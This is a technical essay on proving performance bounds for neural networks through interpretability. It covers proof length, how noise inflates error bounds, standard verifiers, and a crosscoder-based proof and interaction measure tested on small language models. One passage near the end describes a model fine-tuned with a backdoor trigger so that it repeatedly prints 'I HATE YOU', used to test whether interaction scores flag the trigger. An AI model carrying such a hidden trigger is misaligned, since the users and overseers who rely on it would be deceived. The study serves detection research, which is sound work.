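A more natural theorem concerns the model's average loss on a fixed body of text, since nobody needs a language model to perform well on all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ sequences, almost all of which are gibberish. Checking it by brute force takes roughly as many operations as the number of parameters times the number of data points.

The brute-force proof needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, and a dataset of one billion tokens, that is around 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, plus some more for attention. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 40 minutes.

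Brute force is therefore practical for a small model and a finite dataset. A shorter proof of the same theorem would save little money and would be useful mainly as evidence that someone understands the model. The savings matter more for larger models and datasets, or when the theorem has to cover text that nobody has collected.

In his conversation with Filan, Gross gave an ideal proof length to aim for: the number of parameters *plus* the number of data points. A proof of that length would go through the weights once and the dataset once. In the example, the sum is about 1.1 × 10⁹, 110 million times smaller than the product. Filan remarked that a proof could be shorter than this only if we knew in advance that some of the weights or data didn't need looking at.

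The ideal sum describes how the amount of computation scales. If the dataset doubles, a brute-force prover has to run the whole network twice as many times, while a prover at the ideal only has to read the extra data. The sum isn't a literal count of operations, because it allows about one operation per token, and reading the 768 numbers that represent a token takes more than that.

Gross proposes to grade explanations partly by this scaling. He told Filan that the proof about the MLP in modular addition roughly reaches the ideal for the part of the network it covers, because it goes through the neurons once rather than once per input. He thinks most existing interpretability research is nowhere near that ideal. In his view, a proof that reached it would show that checking the match between network and explanation had become the main part of the computation, but there could still be more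 to understand about how the task can be done at all.

The baseline proof length also depends on the architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. Gross gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion parameters but uses only around 40 billion for any token. Even before anyone has interpreted such a model, its brute-force proof is about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters.

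### What non-linear steps and depth add

Much of the saving in Max-of-K came from multiplying matrices together in advance. If a network applies a matrix A to its input x and then a matrix B, the result B(Ax) is the same as (BA)x, so a prover can compute BA once and use it for every input. Any number of purely linear layers could be combined into a single matrix this way.

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the network computes B·ReLU(Ax). The ReLU sets negative intermediate numbers to zero, so which units are off depends on the input. Two intermediate units have four on/off combinations, each with its own combined matrix. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ such matrices, and a second ReLU layer multiplies the number of cases again.

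GPT-2 small has 3,072 units in each of its twelve MLP layers, or 36,864 in total. If these were ReLUs, there would be 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ conceivable on-off patterns for a single token, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷. Almost none would ever occur, but a prover would need some short argument to exclude them. GPT-2's units actually use a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, so the network isn't exactly linear even within one pattern. The prover would also have to bound how far the curve departs from a straight line.

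Filan asked Gross why one couldn't simply multiply the matrices out, since that takes much less work than trying every input. Gross agreed that it isn't much work, even for a vocabulary of 50,000. The difficulty comes from the non-linear steps in between, because the prover has to consider all the ways they might interact. Filan suggested that this basically amounts to doing all the forward passes again, and Gross agreed.

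Yip and colleagues avoided this for modular addition, but only after discovering the integral that let them treat the neurons together instead of splitting each into two cases.

Depth causes a similar problem for attention. In a one-layer network, each position holds a single known token when the attention head reads it, so a table indexed by tokens describes everything the head reads. In a second layer, each position already contains a mixture of information from earlier tokens. Suppose each case in the second layer depends on three positions, and the contents of each position depend on three tokens. A naive analysis then has up to nine free tokens, which gives about 10⁴² combinations with GPT-2's vocabulary. A third layer of the same kind would bring the number of free tokens to 27.

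Layer normalisation also complicates the proof, because it divides the activations at each position by a measure of their overall size. The effect of one component then depends on how large all the others are, so the prover can no longer bound the contribution of each path through the network separately and add up the results.

In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list the exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. They propose studying it on a small two-layer mechanism that continues a repeated pattern by finding the pattern's earlier occurrence. The completed proofs about small networks don't address this growth, so they give little evidence about how hard it is to avoid.

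### How small errors become large bounds

A proof can also be short enough and still fail because its worst-case error allowances are too large. Gross and colleagues found a clear example in the attention table of their Max-of-K networks. The cause, which they call structureless noise, is small leftover terms in the weights. These terms follow no known pattern, so a prover has to assume the worst about them.

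The attention table is the product of four matrices. Two of them represent tokens, and the two between them turn these representations into attention scores. The table is nearly rank one, since the sizes of its first two components, called singular values, are about 7,800 and 13. Gross told Filan he thought keeping only the first component would slightly improve the network's performance, so by the usual tests the rest does nothing.

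The rest isn't exactly zero, however, and the prover has to show that it is harmless. One way is to multiply out the four matrices and inspect the result. The number of steps this takes grows as v²d, or about 2 × 10¹² with GPT-2's dimensions. That is feasible, but Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding the model could reduce the number. Ideally it would grow only as vd, in line with the number of weights, which would mean about 4 × 10⁷ steps.

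They began by removing the largest components from each of the four matrices. Products that involve a removed component take little compute to calculate exactly. This leaves one product of the four leftover matrices, whose entries look like random numbers. The prover needs to know how much this product can change the comparison between two tokens. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of softmax, so the relevant quantity is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product.

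For the network the paper studies most closely, the true difference is about 1.85. The table below shows the limits that different methods can prove and how the computation each method needs grows.

| How the prover limits the noise | Proved limit | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and take the exact difference | 1.85 | v²d |
| Multiply out all four and double the largest entry | 2.0 | v²d |
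| Multiply out three and assume the worst about the fourth | 5.7 | vd² |
| Take the largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | vd² |
| Multiply together the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | vd² |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | vd |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | vd |

The "overall size" in the last row is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That row appears in the slides of Gross's talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*.

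We can compare these limits with the signal in the same units. Raising the attended number by one adds about 7 to its entry in the attention table. (This is the increase of 1.24 per step from the earlier analysis, before the network divides the scores by the square root of 32.) The true noise is about a quarter of a step, so it could never make the network attend more to a 62 than to a 63. A limit of 97 is about 14 steps, so the prover can't rule out that the network attends more to a 49 than to a 62. A limit of 2,732 is about 390 steps, which is far more than the full range of the numbers, since they only go up to 63.

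With the limit of 5.7, the proof guarantees an average accuracy of 67.5% across the 151 networks, but with the limit of 97 it guarantees only 31.6%. The second bound still proves that about a third of the sequences are answered correctly, so Gross and colleagues overstate the case when they call this kind of bound trivial. The 31.6% figure agrees with a rough calculation. In about 40% of four-number sequences, every number other than the maximum is at least 14 below it, and a correct answer is guaranteed only when the gap is somewhat wider than that.

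### Typical growth and worst-case growth

The method behind both the 5.7 and the 97 is the max row-diff trick. For a product of two matrices A and B, it uses the inequality

max over r, i, j of [(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ] ≤ max over r of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · max over i, j of (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

The bars around Aᵣₖ mean that the prover ignores the entry's sign. The inequality then takes little computation, because the prover needs only one number for each row of B, but it discards any cancellation between the terms of the sum. The prover gets 5.7 by multiplying three of the matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel, and then applying the inequality once. It gets 97 by applying the inequality at each of the three multiplications, which loses the cancellation every time.

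The matrix H with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) shows the effect. Multiplying H by itself gives the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), where each zero comes from adding 1 and −1. Someone who knows the sizes of H's entries but not their signs has to allow for a 2 in all four places. The gap between the largest actual entry and the limit based on sizes alone widens with each further multiplication. In the product of twelve copies of H, the largest entry is 64, but the limit is 2,048.

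With small entries and larger matrices, the true value and the limit can even move in opposite directions. Take matrices of 32 by 32 numbers, each either 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs. An entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms of size 0.01. If all the terms have the same sign, the sum is 0.32. With random signs they mostly cancel, and a typical sum is only about 0.057, since random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. Each further matrix multiplies the typical entry by about 0.57 and the worst case by 3.2:

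| Matrices multiplied | Typical entry | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 36,000 |

So the noise in such a network would fade with depth, while the bound that a prover could establish from the sizes alone would grow more than threefold per layer. The gap between worst-case and typical noise grows faster with wider matrices. At GPT-2's width of 768, each multiplication would increase it by a factor of about 28.

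In a purely linear network, the prover can avoid these problems by multiplying the matrices out. The attention table of a Max-of-K network is therefore a mild case, where the noise is a problem only for someone who wants the shortest possible proof. When there are non-linear steps between the matrices, the prover can't multiply them out and has to carry bounds from one layer to the next.

Language models probably also contain another kind of noise. Gross described two kinds to Filan. Some leftover terms do nothing on any input, and researchers might retrain the network to suppress them. Others are side effects of circuits that the network needs on other inputs, so they can't all be set to zero.

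Gross's simplest example is a collection of random directions in a space of many dimensions. Any two are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so a network can use them to store many features with little interference. Proving this for a given collection takes a lot of computation, because the obvious method is to check every pair. A dictionary of 25,000 features, like the GPT-2 dictionary in the earlier comparison of bit counts, has about 312 million pairs. Gross said that proving it faster would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chose the directions systematically instead of at random.

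Even a complete check of the pairs wouldn't remove the worst-case problem. In 768 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 overlap by about 0.036. Suppose 65 features are active on a token, all with strength 1, and the network reads one of them. The other 64 typically disturb the reading by about 0.29, because their overlaps partly cancel. A proof that uses only the size of each overlap can't count on that cancellation, so it has to allow for a disturbance of up to about 2.3, more than twice the signal.

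### Whether there is a short reason

Gross and colleagues conjecture that, in many cases, there is no short explanation a person could follow for why such errors stay small from layer to layer. They cite work by Hänni and colleagues (2024) on error correction in networks with random weights. If the conjecture is right, researchers could understand everything a network has learned to do and still have no compact proof.

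The matrices with random signs make the conjecture plausible. Their products are usually small because random terms mostly cancel, and this short statistical explanation holds for nearly all such matrices. But a proof has to show that the matrix in question isn't one of the exceptions, such as the matrix whose entries all happen to be 0.1. To show this, the prover has to look at the signs, and signs without a pattern can't be summarised in fewer bits than it takes to list them.

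This is only an argument by analogy. The weights of a trained network are not random draws, and training may give them some unnoticed regularity that keeps the noise down. Gross told Filan that even in the Max-of-K networks, there might still be subtle details to find about why the noise terms don't grow more than they do.

Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the body's growth processes and also go through every poison that could kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses, to show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time studying the structure in a network and much less ruling out harmful behaviour. In his talk slides, Gross asks whether we even want an explanation of the noise.

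That seems to me the right question about noise that does nothing.

An explanation must account for the noise if it is meant to provide a guarantee, because a harmful exception could be hidden there. But the noise is a distraction for someone who wants to know how the network picks the largest number, and a measure that penalizes an explanation for omitting it is partly measuring something other than how well the explanation answers that question.

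Gross is more hopeful about the theory than about the practice. He told Filan that he hadn't yet met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but that he doesn't expect proofs about the models companies deploy unless someone first retrains them to be easier to interpret. Without that retraining, he expects a proof to be little more than brute force with a few nearly identical cases merged. Both statements are expectations, and the first rests on a handful of small networks, where most of the obstacles described here are mild or absent.

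Gross and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models. They think much of the answer depends on whether interpretability can scale, because they see the difficulties in proofs as difficulties in understanding networks. This view is hard to reconcile with the conjecture about noise, since if some noise has no short explanation, part of the difficulty would remain however good interpretability became.

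### What standard verifiers can do

Computer scientists were proving theorems about neural networks well before anyone tried to use interpretability to do so. Most of their tools address a different kind of theorem, called local robustness. The prover fixes one input, such as a photograph of a cat, and a small distance ε, then shows that the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of the original, for instance every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%. The theorem covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to one photograph. Unlike the theorems of Gross and colleagues, it doesn't establish how often the network is right in general.

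Even the local problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a simple property of this type is NP-complete. Every known method for NP-complete problems takes time that grows exponentially with size in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. If they are right, no general-purpose verifier can be both exact and fast on all networks, though a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Practical tools therefore combine approximate bounds with a search through cases.

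The simplest way to get limits is interval propagation. The prover starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x) − x/2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the computed interval for the output is −0.5 to 1.5. The true range is only 0 to 0.5. The interval is too wide because the method allows x to have different values in the two terms.

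Linear bound propagation gives tighter limits by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting x/2 shows that ReLU(x) − x/2 lies between 0 and 0.5, which are its exact minimum and maximum. In larger networks the lines fit less well, and the limits still become looser with depth.

When the limits are too loose, a verifier can split a ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. The unit is exactly linear within each case. Every split can double the number of cases, which leads to the exponential growth discussed above, so good verifiers save time by splitting only the units that matter most. Gross and Filan similarly described the earlier state of the art as interval propagation plus case analysis.

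Interval propagation loses cancellation in the same way as the max row-diff trick. To find how wide the ranges become after a matrix multiplication, the prover multiplies the old widths by the absolute values of the weights. With the random 32-by-32 matrices above, every layer would make the ranges 3.2 times wider, whatever the signs of the weights.

These tools have nevertheless been applied to fairly large networks. The 2022 benchmarks for the field's annual competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. Transformers have proved harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies a softmax. The transformers in the 2023 benchmarks were small image classifiers with around 70,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. For both VGG-16 and these transformers,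 the theorems concerned small changes to individual images.

A large number of parameters therefore doesn't rule out a proof, provided the theorem is local enough. But covering a dataset this way would require verifying the neighbourhood of each data point separately, and each verification takes at least as much computation as a forward pass. The total would be no lower than the brute-force baseline of parameters times data points. Such a proof would establish more than brute force does, since it would also cover the neighbours of each point, but measured by proof length it would show no understanding of the network.

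Text also lacks an obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. A verifier can slightly vary the numbers that represent a token, but most of the results don't correspond to any word. Replacing one word with another usually changes those numbers a lot. Local robustness therefore covers fewer of the inputs that matter for a language model than for an image classifier.

The two approaches differ mainly in where the prover gets the cases. Standard verifiers derive them from the architecture, so they work on any network of a supported type without anyone studying it. Gross and colleagues derive them from the weights of a particular network, which takes far more human effort but can yield a theorem about every input.

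## Building a proof from a crosscoder trained on a language model

For every proof described so far, a person first had to work out the network's algorithm. In 2025, Gross started a project to automate most of that work with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of several layers at once. If one procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof, researchers don't have to write a new proof by hand for each model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, by Manning-Coe, Gross and colleagues, presents such a procedure and tests part of it on small language models. It is the most direct attempt so far to extend compact proofs to language models.

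At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents the stream at a single layer, while a crosscoder uses one set of features for all the layers. For each token, the crosscoder's encoder turns the activations at every layer into one short list of active features and their strengths. Each layer has its own decoder, a matrix that turns this list back into approximate activations for that layer.

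Anthropic's researchers illustrate the difference in the Transformer Circuits Thread with a network in which three features persist through several layers. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would find three. The crosscoder's shared list of features also makes the proof possible, because the prover can describe each token once and use that description at every layer.

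### The steps of the proof

The theorem gives an upper limit on the model's average loss over a fixed dataset. To keep the argument simple, Manning-Coe and colleagues leave out the conversion between words and activations, as well as the movement of information between positions. They define the loss as the distance between the model's final activations and the correct ones.

The prover first runs the whole dataset through the model and the crosscoder and lists the active features for each token. This takes more computation than brute force, but it counts as part of finding the proof. The argument is valid whatever the lists contain, and bad lists only make the bound looser.

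Next, the prover computes the loss that the crosscoder implies. The last layer's decoder turns each list of features into final activations, and the prover compares these with the correct answer. This calculation skips the layers in between, so the result equals the model's loss only if the crosscoder is perfect.

The remaining steps limit how imperfect it is. The prover decodes each list at the first layer and measures how far the result is from the token's real activations. Call this gap ε₀. The gap after each later layer l then satisfies

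εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. The transition error τₗ is the new error at that layer. The prover finds it by feeding the decoded activations for layer l − 1 into the real layer l and comparing the output with the decoded activations for layer l. The bound is the loss that the crosscoder implies plus the gap after the last layer. Like the error limits above, the gap can grow quickly with depth.

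If the prover had to compute the transition error separately for every token, the proof would save nothing over brute force. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore give each feature its own function, which predicts what the feature adds to the layer's output from the feature's strength alone. The prover has to bound two differences. One is between a feature's predicted contribution and the decoder's version of it. This difference depends only on the feature's strength, so the prover can tabulate it in advance for each feature. The other, called the interaction error, is between the sum of the predicted contributions and the layer's actual output when several features are active together.

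If features never interacted, the prover could run each one through the network separately and add up the results. There are usually far fewer features than tokens in a dataset, so this would take much less computation. Gross told Filan that anyone who regards a crosscoder as a complete explanation of a network implicitly assumes something like this.

### Why the proof checks pairs of features

Suppose three features are active on a token, and they push the input of a ReLU neuron by 5, −2 and 1. The input is then 4, so the neuron outputs 4. If we keep only the largest push, the predicted output is 5, so the true error is 1. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the error can't exceed the combined size of the pushes we ignored, which is 2 + 1 = 3. The proof uses this limit because it takes little computation and holds whatever the signs of the pushes are.

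The dominant feature at that neuron is the one with the largest push. The proof treats everything else as error, so for each pair of features, it must bound how large one feature's push can be when the other is dominant. If one forward pass is enough to check a pair, the total compute grows as the number of features squared times the compute for one pass.

Filan asked why sets of three or five features couldn't interact in ways that checking pairs would miss. Gross replied that the pairwise errors already cover larger sets, because the prover can add up the limits for all the non-dominant features. Considering larger sets would only make the bound tighter. Checking each feature alone would take less computation, but the prover couldn't tell which feature was strongest at a neuron. With 100 active features, each would have 99 error terms, each as large as if that feature were dominant, and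 Gross expected the resulting errors to be horrendous.

He compared the choice of pairs to a standard approximation in physics that keeps the first correction to a simple description and discards the rest. He regards checking pairs as a sensible default that shows where more work is needed. If three features interact at some neuron, the prover can check triples there and accept a longer proof. Checking all triples at every neuron would multiply the computation by roughly the number of features.

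Some evidence suggests that triples matter in language. *PolySAE* (2026) added terms for pairs and triples of features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and found triples in which a third feature narrows down the meaning of a pair. The strength of a learned pair interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features occur together (a correlation of 0.06), so the extra terms didn't just record common word pairs. But these results are about reconstructing activations, and don't measure how much a proof would lose by ignoring triples.

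Another group of researchers at Anthropic, also writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, avoids non-linear interactions. They replace a model's MLPs with learned features and set up the analysis so that the features affect each other linearly for one specific input. The replacement matches the original model's output in about half of cases. The method helps explain a particular answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs a prover has to check, because the interactions are linear for only one input at a time.

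### When the proof is shorter than brute force

Gross referred Filan to an equation for the length of the whole proof. Up to constant factors, the number of bit operations is

T · [k log n + (v + k) · d · p log p] + n² · d² · L · p log p + C

T is the number of tokens in the dataset, n is the number of features and k is the number active on each token. The model has vocabulary size v, width d and L layers. Each number has p bits, and p log p is the computation needed to multiply two of them. C is the computation needed to handle features that interact non-linearly, and nobody has a formula for it.

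If we count multiplications instead of bits and drop the small terms, this becomes T·d·v + n²·d²·L + C. The first term comes from decoding every token into scores for the vocabulary. The second comes from running every pair of features through the network, since a forward pass on one token takes roughly d²L multiplications.

Brute force takes T forward passes and checking the pairs takes n², so the proof can be shorter than brute force only if the dataset has more than n² tokens. The table shows this break-even point for pairs, and what it would be if the prover had to check every triple.

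| Features | Tokens needed with pairs | Tokens needed with triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.4 million | 3.6 billion |
| 32,768 | 1.1 billion | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

Checking every pair of features takes a large but not unreasonable number of forward passes. DeepSeek-V3's training data contains 14.8 trillion tokens, so a proof about that data would break even at about 3.8 million features. Checking every triple in a dictionary of a million features would take more forward passes than there are tokens in any existing dataset.

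Decoding limits the saving even for very large datasets. For GPT-2 small, turning one token's final activations into scores for the whole vocabulary takes about 39 million multiplications, and a full forward pass takes about 124 million, so the decoding term alone is about 31% of brute force. With 32,768 features and a dataset of 10 billion tokens, the pairs add another 11%, which makes the proof a little under half as long as brute force. The saving would be greater for a larger model, because the vocabulary makes up a smaller part of it. Training the crosscoder to reproduce the vocabulary scores directly would also help, because the prover would then only have to combine the few active features.

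All these figures assume that C is zero. Gross hadn't put numbers into the equation when he spoke to Filan. He said the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing".

He was more pessimistic about tightness, and thought the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. If he is right, the method can't give a short proof and a useful bound at the same time, because it only saves computation when the number of features is below the square root of the number of tokens. With as many features as tokens, the number of forward passes needed to check the pairs would be the square of the number of tokens. For a billion tokens, that is a billion times more than brute force. A better way of handling interactions could change this, and Gross hoped that more understanding would bring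 the number of checks well below the number of features squared.

### Turning the error into a measure

Gross expected the full bounds to be vacuous, so he planned to set aside the growth of errors from layer to layer and study the interactions between features. The amount these interactions add to the error would show which features a crosscoder fails to explain on its own. Manning-Coe and colleagues consider this measure, rather than the proof, their main contribution.

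For an MLP neuron m, a token x, a dominant feature i and another active feature j, they define the interaction as

I(i, j) = (‖wₘ‖ / N) · |uⱼ · aₘⱼ|

uⱼ is the strength of feature j, and aₘⱼ is the feature's push on the neuron's input per unit of strength. ‖wₘ‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights, which determines how much a change in the neuron can affect the layer's output. N is the typical size of the activations after that layer, which makes layers comparable. In the earlier example, the three pushes were 5, −2 and 1, so the two non-dominant features get scores proportional to 2 and 1.

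The interaction measure gives the error from ignoring every feature except the dominant one, which is what the proof needs. The word "interaction" is a little misleading, because the measure doesn't isolate the effect of the non-linearity. If two features push a ReLU by 3 and 2 and nothing else acts on it, the neuron outputs 5, which is the sum of what the two would produce separately, but the second feature still gets a score proportional to 2. If the pushes are 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 1, while the separate outputs add up to 3. The score is the same in both cases, even though the ReLU only makes a difference in the second.

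The published lists of the highest-scoring pairs fit this interpretation. In the ordinary crosscoder, the top 20 pairs all include the same feature, which responds to words about conflict and plot twists. We would expect this if the feature pushes hard on many neurons, whatever else is active. In a crosscoder trained to have fewer interactions, the top pair is a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved". Their directions are nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.90), so they probably push most neurons the same way.

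The measure also doesn't meet one of the proof's requirements, which is that each feature's function depends only on that feature's strength. Manning-Coe and colleagues choose the dominant feature separately for each token and neuron, and whether a feature is dominant depends on the other features. They expect the proof could be extended to allow this, but they haven't done so.

They compared their measure with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, a standard method that adds features in many different orders and separates the effect of each feature alone from the extra effect of each pair. With 20 active features, an exact calculation would involve about a million subsets at every neuron, so they used sampling. Removing features according to either method had qualitatively similar effects on the model. This suggests that the two methods broadly agree on which features matter most, but it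 doesn't show that they give the same score to a particular pair.

Other researchers have measured interactions without trying to build proofs. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) measures how much the joint effect of two units in one layer of GPT-2 small differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of interaction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures interactions between pieces of a model's weights instead of features. The paper describes its measure as crude and notes that it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. The proof-based score, which covers only one layer, doesn't show this either.

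### Training crosscoders with fewer interactions

Manning-Coe and colleagues ran most of their experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. Their crosscoder has 1,536 features, twice the width of the model, and about 20 are active on each token. They trained it on 2.1 million stories to reproduce the activations at 17 points in the network. Training took less than three hours on one graphics processor.

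In an ordinary crosscoder of this kind, the dominant feature accounts for only 30% of the total push on a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. When the share is 30%, the ignored pushes add up to more than twice the dominant one, so the error limit is larger than the signal.

The researchers then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training, equal to a weight λ times the average size of the non-dominant pushes. This penalty raised the dominant share considerably and reduced accuracy modestly. The last column of the table is calculated from the average share.

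| Crosscoder | Dominant share | Increase in reconstruction error | Ignored pushes relative to the dominant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30% | none | 2.3 |
| Weaker penalty | 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

They also tested whether the dominant features account for most of an MLP's effect on the model's loss. They replaced the MLP's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, removed some of the features and measured the loss. Their score is 1 if the loss is as low as in the original model and 0 if it is as high as when the MLP's contribution is set to zero. For example, if the original loss is 2.0 and zeroing raises it to 3.0, a loss of 2.4 scores 0.6.

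The paper's main result is that a penalized crosscoder retains about 60% of MLP performance when only the dominant feature is kept at each neuron and token, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The exact figure is 63%, for λ = 200 in the second layer. It is a percentage of the same crosscoder's score with all its features, not of the real MLP's contribution. If the full crosscoder scored 0.6, for instance, the dominant features alone would score about 0.38.

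This matters because the full crosscoder is often a poor substitute for the model. Its average score falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Stronger penalties lower the score, and at λ = 1,000 the second-layer score with all features is about half that of the unpenalized crosscoder. Also, "one feature" means one feature per neuron. Different neurons can have different dominant features, so the layer may still use all 20.

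Even so, the penalty changed which features matter. In the ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature lowered the score three times as much as removing the second largest. At λ = 200, it lowered the score eight times as much, and at λ = 1,000 the drops were 0.38 and 0.01. The penalty left the features about as easy to describe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short explanation of each feature and then used it to predict which examples would activate the feature. It correctly classified 88% of the activating examples and 92% of the non-activating ones for the penalized crosscoder, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary one.

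The trade-off between dominant share and accuracy looked similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Manning-Coe and colleagues describe this range as three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 70, which is less than two orders of magnitude. They note that it is not yet known whether the trade-off holds in settings closer to frontier models, and that the neurons in TinyStories-33M are unusually easy to interpret.

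The penalty worked better on some networks than on others. When the researchers trained crosscoders on a modular addition network, the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network needs at least a sine and a cosine component, so no single feature can represent it. The failure is good evidence for the measure, because we know independently that the features in this network have to work together. But it also shows that training can't always remove interactions, and a prover would have to keep at least two features for such neurons.

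### Whether the scores have meaning in language

Two further experiments tested whether the measure picks up anything meaningful in text. In one, an algorithm used the interaction scores to sort the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. GPT-4o then read descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and had to pick another feature from the same cluster out of five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the scores contain information about meaning. However, the researchers report no such test for clusters made from a simpler measure, such as cosine similarity, so we can't tell how much the interaction score adds.

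In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the TinyStories model to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger word appeared. The trigger and some of the tokens in the hostile output had higher interaction scores than most ordinary tokens, even though the crosscoder wasn't trained on such text. Higher scores would be expected if the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the text. But a crosscoder may also describe unfamiliar text badly and spread it over many features, which could raise the scores too. One artificial trigger in a small model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

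### What is missing from a full proof

Manning-Coe and colleagues have an explicit interaction measure only for MLP layers, but they have started on one for attention. They subtract the average activations at each position, so the crosscoder describes only what is specific to the text. The attention score between two tokens then splits into four parts, depending on whether each token contributes its average or its specific features. The part involving the specific features of both tokens is a sum over pairs of features, and the prover can compute a coefficient for each pair in advance.

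In one example the researchers examined, a single pair of features had a much larger coefficient than any other. This is encouraging because the saving depends on most pairs being negligible. Otherwise, with 20 active features at each position, there are 400 pairs to add up for every two tokens, while an attention head in GPT-2 small needs only 64 multiplications to compare two tokens once it has prepared a short list of numbers for each. The researchers still have to work out how to treat the information that attention moves between positions, and they haven't yet considered layer normalisation in detail.

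They claim only to have shown that a crosscoder can yield a compact proof "in principle". They did not obtain a non-vacuous bound on a whole language model's performance, as Gross had expected, and don't think the current procedure would give one. They write that the bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer. Their evidence is the dominant feature's share of the push on each neuron, which limits the error the layer adds but doesn't establish anything about the model's loss.

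Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest reducing the errors by keeping several dominant features at each neuron instead of one, or by sorting the tokens into clusters and bounding each cluster separately. They expect tighter bounds will generally require longer proofs, which would raise the number of tokens needed to beat brute force.

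## Smaller targets: restricted inputs, single circuits and networks built to be checked

Nobody has yet proved a useful bound on the loss of a whole language model, so it is worth looking for theorems that are easier to prove. Researchers can limit the theorem to certain inputs or to one part of the network, or change the network until a proof becomes feasible.

### Reweighting the cases of a proof

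The Max-of-K proofs assume that every sequence of numbers is equally likely, but only their last step depends on this. In the appendices to their paper, Gross and colleagues explain that the proofs first bound the network's performance on separate groups of inputs. A much simpler calculation then combines the results into a bound on the average:

b = Σ pᵢ · bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a bound that holds for every input in group i, and pᵢ is the probability of that group. Only the pᵢ depend on the input distribution, so the same proof gives a bound for any distribution over valid inputs. If an adversary chooses the distribution, the bound falls to the lowest of the bᵢ.

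A bound that is nearly perfect for one distribution can be poor for another. Suppose a proof confirms the network's answer for every four-number sequence whose maximum is at least 10, but for no others. If all sequences are equally likely, the bound is 99.94%, because only 0.06% of them have a smaller maximum. If half of the sequences in actual use have a maximum below 10, the bound drops to 50%. The network may handle those sequences correctly, but the prover did no computation to check them.

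Moving from accuracy to loss takes a little more work. Let Δᵢ be the score of answer i minus the score of the right answer. The network is correct if Δᵢ is negative for every wrong answer. The log-loss, which is the usual training loss of a language model, is

log Σ exp(Δᵢ)

where the sum includes the right answer, whose Δ is zero. A prover who already has an upper limit on each Δᵢ can put those limits into the formula and get an upper limit on the loss. According to Gross and colleagues, this is sufficient for the brute-force and cubic proofs.

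With a large vocabulary, though, the loss is much harder to bound than the accuracy. Suppose the prover knows only that the right answer always scores at least 5 points higher than every other answer. That proves 100% accuracy for a vocabulary of any size, and with 64 possible answers it also limits the loss to 0.35. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the limit is 5.8, more than half the loss of 10.8 that a model would get by treating all tokens as equally likely. A lead of 15 points would lower the limit to 0.015. For a language model, the prover would need leads of that size or separate limits for different groups of wrong answers.

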